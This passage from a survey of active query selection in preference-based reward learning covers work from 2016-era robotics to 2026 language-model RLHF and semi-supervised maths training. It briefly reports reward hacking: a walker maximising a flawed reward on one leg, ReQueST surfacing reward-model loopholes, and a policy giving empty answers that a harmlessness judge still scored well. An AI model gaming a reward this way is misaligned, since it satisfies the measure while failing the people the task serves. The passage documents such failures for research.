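summed over the possible answers. For two options this is highest when each is equally likely, as in a game of twenty questions where every question should split the remaining possibilities in half. The objective is also submodular, meaning that a question removes less the more questions have come before it. This gives a guarantee that choosing one question at a time won't do too much worse than planning the whole sequence. Sadigh and colleagues generated both trajectories from scratch instead of picking them from recorded driving. In simulation, their method converged faster than versions that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories.

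*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that shows someone the same trajectory twice. The person is equally likely to pick either copy whatever their preferences are, so the formula gives 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the maximum for two options, even though the answer reveals nothing. The method had worked in practice because the optimiser usually got stuck on some other question before finding this one. It could still produce questions that were nearly as uninformative, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

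Bıyık and colleagues choose the question Q with the highest mutual information between the answer q and the weights:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)].

H is entropy, which for a two-way choice runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would be if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the weights that are still plausible. A question scores well when people with different preferences would answer it differently, but each would find the choice easy.

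The two pairs from the earlier example show the difference, if the three reward models are treated as three equally likely sets of weights. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so volume removal gives both the maximum score, and the first term of the mutual information is 1 bit for both. For the pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the second term is the average of the entropies under the three models, which are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits. That average is 0.65 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.35 bits. For the pair where every model predicts 0.5, the second term is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

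In a user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. They rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Participants in the two simulated settings also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Adding an "about equal" button helps volume removal a good deal, because a pair of identical trajectories is no longer its ideal question. Even so, robots still learned faster with mutual information, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also found.

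The formula's estimate of how easy a question is depends entirely on its model of how people choose, which is essentially the Bradley–Terry model again. A clip that confuses people for a reason outside that model, such as missing context, can still get a high score. Another restriction is that the reward must be a weighted sum of features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) relaxed this in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* by modelling the reward with a Gaussian process.

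Mutual information also gives a simple rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the effort of answering each question from the information it is expected to give, and stop when no question's information exceeds its penalty. This avoids the problem that Krueger and colleagues found with looking only one query ahead. An answer counts as information even if it doesn't change a decision yet, and later questions can't be expected to be worth more than the best one available now. However, someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth.

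### Getting more from each answer

By 2021 the largest reductions in human feedback in deep reinforcement learning were coming from changes to parts of training other than the choice of comparisons. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes to the 2017 method. First, before people compare any clips, the agent explores without a task, earning an internal reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips people see then show varied movements instead of random twitching. Second, whenever the reward model changes, the system recalculates the predicted reward for all the agent's past experience, so that old episodes remain useful for training. This is semi-supervised reinforcement learning in practice, since nobody judged most of those episodes.

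On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher and matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method used up to 2,100 comparisons and still performed worse than its own baseline trained on the true reward. When the researchers gave the feedback themselves, a simulated robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017, although neither team tried to find the minimum. Human feedback also corrected a fault in a hand-written reward that had let a simulated walker earn the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the walker learned to walk on both legs.

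PEBBLE also shows more clearly where query selection helps. Picking uncertain pairs beat picking random ones on the four-legged Quadruped, but made no difference on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. One of the rules that worked on Quadruped was the entropy of a single model's prediction, which can't distinguish a pair the model has more to learn about from one whose answer is random. It may have worked because the simulated teacher always answered correctly, so a prediction of 50% could only mean that the model had more to learn.

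Real people do make mistakes, so most of the same team built a benchmark with simulated teachers that are imperfect in different ways. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, define six:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the better clip more likely, following the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
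| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the clips are about equally good |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The myopic teacher discounts each earlier step by a further 10%. The last ten steps of a 50-step clip therefore carry about 65% of the weight.

Wrong answers hurt performance the most. Both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method often performed poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. A standard remedy, softening the labels so that the model never treats them as certain, barely helped. On Quadruped, the teachers that could skip a question or declare a tie were more useful than the Oracle, which had to pick a winner even when the clips were almost equally good.

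Lee and colleagues then compared query rules on Quadruped. The two uncertainty rules, ensemble disagreement and single-model entropy, performed best. Coverage, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, did no better than random choice and took longer to run. Adding coverage to either uncertainty rule made it worse. The agent performed better with the uncertainty rules even though they drew more ties from the Equal teacher; a tie is still informative if the model didn't predict it.

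This ranking comes from a single task, the one where PEBBLE had already found that selection helps. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) suggests why the results vary so much. In its tests on a fixed set of recordings of a running robot, ensemble disagreement beat random choice whether training began with 25, 50 or 100 comparisons, but the advantage was clearest at 50. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train models whose disagreements are informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without selection. If that holds more widely, selection should help most on tasks hard enough to need many labels, once the reward model has learned the basics.

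*SURF* (2022) also uses the pairs that nobody labels, through self-training: when the reward model's confidence in its prediction for a pair exceeds a threshold, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label. If the threshold were 95%, a pair whose first clip had a 97% predicted chance of being preferred would join the training data as though a person had chosen that clip, and a pair at 80% would not. SURF also trains on shortened versions of each clip, on the assumption that trimming a few moments rarely changes which clip is better. Added to PEBBLE, the two techniques reduced the number of human labels needed on a range of walking and manipulation tasks. Active selection and pseudo-labelling complement each other, because people label pairs the model is uncertain about and the model labels pairs it is confident about. But if the model is confident and wrong, it will be trained on its own mistake,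 and a selection rule based on uncertainty is unlikely to send that pair to a person.

### Asking about something other than recorded behaviour

Most of the deep-learning methods above have people judge things the agent has already done. That's a problem when the behaviour is dangerous. For example, a car has to drive off the road before anyone can label the clip as bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, which avoids this by first learning a model of how the environment responds to actions, then using the model to generate imaginary episodes for a person to rate.

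ReQueST generates episodes to maximise one of four scores: high predicted reward, low predicted reward, disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, or novelty compared with earlier queries. The high-reward episodes are especially useful for safety because they are likely to exploit any loophole in the reward model, and a person can then give them a low rating before a real agent finds the loophole. In simulated navigation and car-racing tasks, ReQueST needed fewer queries than earlier methods and detected this kind of reward hacking before deployment. The most helpful score depended on the task and on how much data the system already had. ReQueST must also balance informative episodes against realistic ones, because a person's rating of an impossible scene may not be much use. It can only reveal hazards that its model of the environment can represent.

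Another approach is to question the designer who writes the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. A designer who tests a robot only on grass and gravel may write a reward that works well there but gives no sensible value to lava. The robot should infer that the reward is good enough for grass and gravel, remain uncertain about lava, and be careful around it.

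Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a series of questions. The designer sees several candidate reward functions and picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The algorithm chooses the candidates whose comparison should reveal most about the true reward, for example by reducing the entropy of the distribution over possible true rewards. All the candidates can be flawed, since a choice between two bad behaviours still reveals something about what the designer values. In new test environments, the method did substantially better than inferring the goal from a single hand-written reward. It could even infer a nonlinear reward from questions about simple linear ones. But the designer must judge the consequences of a whole reward function, which is harder than comparing two-second clips.

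Lindner and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, share the aim of Daniel and colleagues' 2015 rule, which skips questions whose answers wouldn't change the policy. Their algorithm keeps a set of policies that could still turn out to be optimal and finds the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then picks the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference:

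I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer),

where G(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn. Suppose two delivery routes share their first ten streets and then split. The reward for the shared streets cancels out, so the algorithm asks only about the streets after the split, even if it knows less about the shared ones. The rule works with ratings and comparisons alike, and across several simulated environments it did as well as earlier methods or better with significantly fewer queries. In exchange it needs more computation, because the algorithm has to keep training candidate policies to find out which ones are still in contention.

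## Choosing what to label when training language models, 2022 to 2026

In language-model training, the policy is the language model, an episode is usually one response to a prompt, and people compare two responses instead of two video clips. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work. One successful summarising model had needed nearly that many comparisons. An earlier project had collected 60,000, but its model mostly learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed time pressure, which led labellers to favour copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate.

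Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble disagreement could reduce the number of labels needed to train a reward model. Their 417-million-parameter model predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. People had already compared about 93,000 pairs, but the algorithm could use only 4,096 of their answers. At each step, it drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the answer for the one it ranked highest. The researchers tried ranking pairs by ensemble disagreement, by a single model's uncertainty, and by the reward that a randomly chosen ensemble member predicted. None of the three did significantly better than random choice.

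To find out why, they trained a model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on this model's labels, which let them measure each ensemble's error exactly. Disagreement predicted error only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and only 0.36 for one of 42.

The likely cause is that every member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model. The copies differed only in a randomly initialised final layer and in which comparisons they trained on, so they probably shared many of the same mistakes. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each model close to the original, but this also keeps the ensemble members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several separate models, though they didn't test this. Their task may also have limited how much choosing labels could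 help. Even after training on all the labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people only 62% of the time, and the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs.

### A hundred small heads

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind later got much better results with a single pretrained model by building the diversity into it. Their reward model is based on Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. The body of the network processes a prompt and response, and small networks called heads each turn the result into a reward. One head supplies the reward for training the policy, and another 100 are used only to measure uncertainty.

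Each of those 100 heads adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, the learning network can compensate for the random one, so the heads come to agree. The random networks keep the heads' predictions apart where labels are few. Together, the heads increase the size of the reward model by less than 5%.

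For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, giving 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm queries the pair on which the 100 heads disagree most. One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The lowest-ranked pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and choosing between them would help determine the comment's sentiment.

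After every 64 comparisons, the system updates the reward model and then the policy. A response's training signal is

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that it beats the response it is paired with. Without the small positive constant ε, performance eventually fell sharply during training.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the initial policy, so the tenfold gain combines the effects of choosing queries and of updating the policy as labels arrive. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that queries two of the 16 responses at random. It did much better than offline training, and choosing the pair by disagreement brought a further large improvement. The heads used for selection were also more complex, but a more complex head hadn't helped the other methods. Selection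 therefore explains part of the tenfold gain, but not all of it. The benefit of online updating fits the 2017 Pong result, where labels collected at the start were a poor guide to later play.

A simulator, rather than people, supplied the labels in the comparison and scored the finished policies, so a policy could gain from learning the simulator's quirks. The simulator was built on the larger model Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes but real people may not follow.

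The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with one million labels matching a billion for offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation from experiments with up to 200,000 labels. It fits each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are fitted constants. A larger b means that the method improves faster as labels accumulate. Growing from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

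### When random choice does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent advantage from selection. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability since the start of training as a reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the current policy, π₀ the initial one, and β a scaling constant. If training has made response y to prompt x more likely, its implied reward is positive.

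Their selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest policy entropy, meaning those for which the policy's responses are the least predictable. Among these, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems are possible, even if the policy has already learned which kind people like. A large reward difference means the policy already strongly favours one response. The method of Asghari and colleagues selects pairs on which different reward heads disagree, so the negative result for one rule doesn't refute the other.

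Oh and colleagues used labels from AI judges to train four models, with up to seven billion parameters, to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, selecting what to label at random produced a higher win rate than active selection for all three models tested. The largest gap was 85% versus 66%, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With another strong judge, the differences were small for two of the three models, and random selection did better for the third.

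Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained with a safety judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection but barely changed under active selection. The random-selection results varied greatly across three training runs, which suggests that occasional collapses caused most of the loss. In one example with this model and judge, the policy eventually gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts while its win rate stayed above 70%, presumably because the judge scored empty responses as harmless. Stronger base models collapsed less often, so they had less to gain from active selection.

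Each cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, a ratio of 20.2. The extra computing could be worthwhile when labels are expensive, but in these experiments it didn't reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given win rate.

### Large gaps or close calls

The best pair of responses for improving a reward model may be a poor one for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows this by using the same selection rules for both. The system sends each prompt to a pool of 30 language models, uses an ensemble of reward heads to predict the quality of the responses, and selects two for labelling. Another language model, Qwen 3 235B, scores these for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average score is labelled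 as preferred.

The table shows how much the resulting data improved a policy's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on a separate benchmark. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Pair selected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that each look likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
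| Likely best and likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large model and small model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two rules that select for large quality differences did well in both columns. With them, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that the system needs as little as one-sixth of the labels. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. The savings are still hypothetical because the researchers computed the judge's scores for every prompt in advance to make comparisons easier.

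A policy trained with DPO learns directly from the selected pairs, and a clear contrast gives it a less noisy signal than two similar answers. The most uncertain pair may still be informative for a reward model. This difference could help explain why uncertainty worked so well for Asghari and colleagues. Their system queries uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, but trains the policy largely on pairs in which the reward model ranks one response near the top of the 16 and the other near the bottom.

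It's less clear why a large predicted difference helped here but not in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. One possible reason is that Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from the policy being trained, while the ActiveUltraFeedback pool ranged from models with half a billion parameters to one with 671 billion, which would have made real differences in quality easier to find. In fact, assuming that a large Qwen model's answer beats a small one's gave the best policy result in the table without any labels. The same assumption worked badly for reward models, and its advantage for policies disappeared under two alternatives to DPO.

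Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead argue for labelling near-ties. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair. Suppose the model estimates that the reward difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but every value in its range favours the same response. A label for the second pair is more useful because its range includes values favouring either response. Their method therefore considers the width of each range relative to the size of the estimated difference.

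### Learning from problems without answers

Many maths and logic problems have answers that a program can check. Developers use these problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The label is each problem's correct answer, so one label lets the program mark any number of attempts. Finding correct answers can still be expensive in specialised fields.

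One way to train without labels is majority voting, which uses the policy's most common answer as a pseudo-label. Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times. Five attempts give the answer 12, and three give the correct answer, 15. Majority voting assigns a reward of 1 to the five wrong attempts and 0 to the three correct ones. A common training method then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation to get each attempt's advantage, and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Here the wrong attempts get +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29, so the update makes the policy more likely to answer 12. With the true label, the signs would be reversed.

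The next time the policy tries the problem, even more attempts may answer 12. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tracked this feedback loop in several models. Performance improved at first but dropped sharply after the pseudo-labels became less accurate. When the researchers used the true answers to remove the incorrect pseudo-labels, training stayed stable. SURF avoided some bad pseudo-labels by accepting only confident predictions, but agreement between attempts is a weaker sign of confidence when training rewards agreement.

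*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of labelled problems to decide which pseudo-labels to trust. It records how the pass rate on each problem changes during training. The pass rate is the share of attempts that are correct or, for unlabelled problems, the share that match the majority answer. After an initial period of training on labelled problems only, the method adds unlabelled problems whose pass rates have changed in a similar way to the average for labelled problems.

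The method measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two sequences of pass rates, treated as vectors. If the average labelled problem went from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, an unlabelled problem that went from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999. One that stayed at 0.9 throughout has a similarity of 0.926, so it would rank lower despite its higher agreement. Similarity is indirect evidence of correctness, since a policy could gradually settle on a wrong answer, but the researchers found that problems with more similar sequences tended to have better results.

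A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems averaged 45.6% on maths benchmarks, effectively tying with the same model trained on 45,000 labelled problems, which averaged 45.5%. The semi-supervised model scored lower on two of the benchmarks, although the paper's abstract reports higher scores on all of them. Its lead was clearer on three tests outside mathematics, where it averaged 59.7% against 57.3%. Training on the 4,000 labelled problems alone gave 43.1% on maths, so the unlabelled problems added 2.5 percentage points.

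### Trust, query or drop

Yang and colleagues choose which unlabelled problems to train on, but the labelled set is fixed in advance. This resembles the passive version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in the 2016 definition. Wang and colleagues propose an active method, CARE, which selects the problems to label as training proceeds.

CARE first measures how much damage a wrong pseudo-label would do. The score is the distance ‖A − Ã‖, where A is the list of advantages under the true label and Ã is the list under the pseudo-label, so a correct pseudo-label scores zero. In the example with answers 12 and 15, every advantage has the wrong sign, so the two updates point in opposite directions and the score reaches its maximum for eight attempts, about 5.7.

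CARE can't compute this score without the true label, so it trains two small classifiers to predict what it needs. They use the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and how its answers are distributed. For each batch of problems, CARE then makes three decisions:

1. It trusts the majority answer on the problems where the first classifier considers it most likely to be correct. The less certain the classifier is, the less weight the problem gets in training.
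2. Among the remaining problems, it queries those where the second classifier predicts the largest score.
3. It drops the rest from that update.

For an eight-billion-parameter model, CARE trusted 25% of each batch, queried 20% and dropped 55%. The queried labels also trained the classifiers. The model averaged 43.59% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.59% for a model trained with every label. Labelling a random 20% and using majority votes for the rest gave 35.46%, slightly worse than the 36.52% achieved with no labels.

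Better queries explain only part of that eight-point gap. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that used the true answers to query the problems with the highest actual scores, but kept majority votes for the rest. It reached 39.51%. CARE did better even though it had to predict the scores, so part of its advantage must come from how it handles the problems it doesn't query. Random labelling and the other baselines also improved without their pseudo-labelled problems. But selection still helped, since CARE did worse when it chose its queries at random from the problems it had flagged as unreliable.

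CARE's score reflects how much a label would change the current update, not how badly the policy is failing. If a minority of the eight attempts are correct, the score is above 4. If none are correct but they differ, it is about 2.8. If all eight give the same wrong answer, every attempt gets the same reward under either label, so the advantages and the score are all zero. Training on that problem does no immediate harm, but the zero score gives no reason to request the correct answer, so the mistake stays uncorrected.
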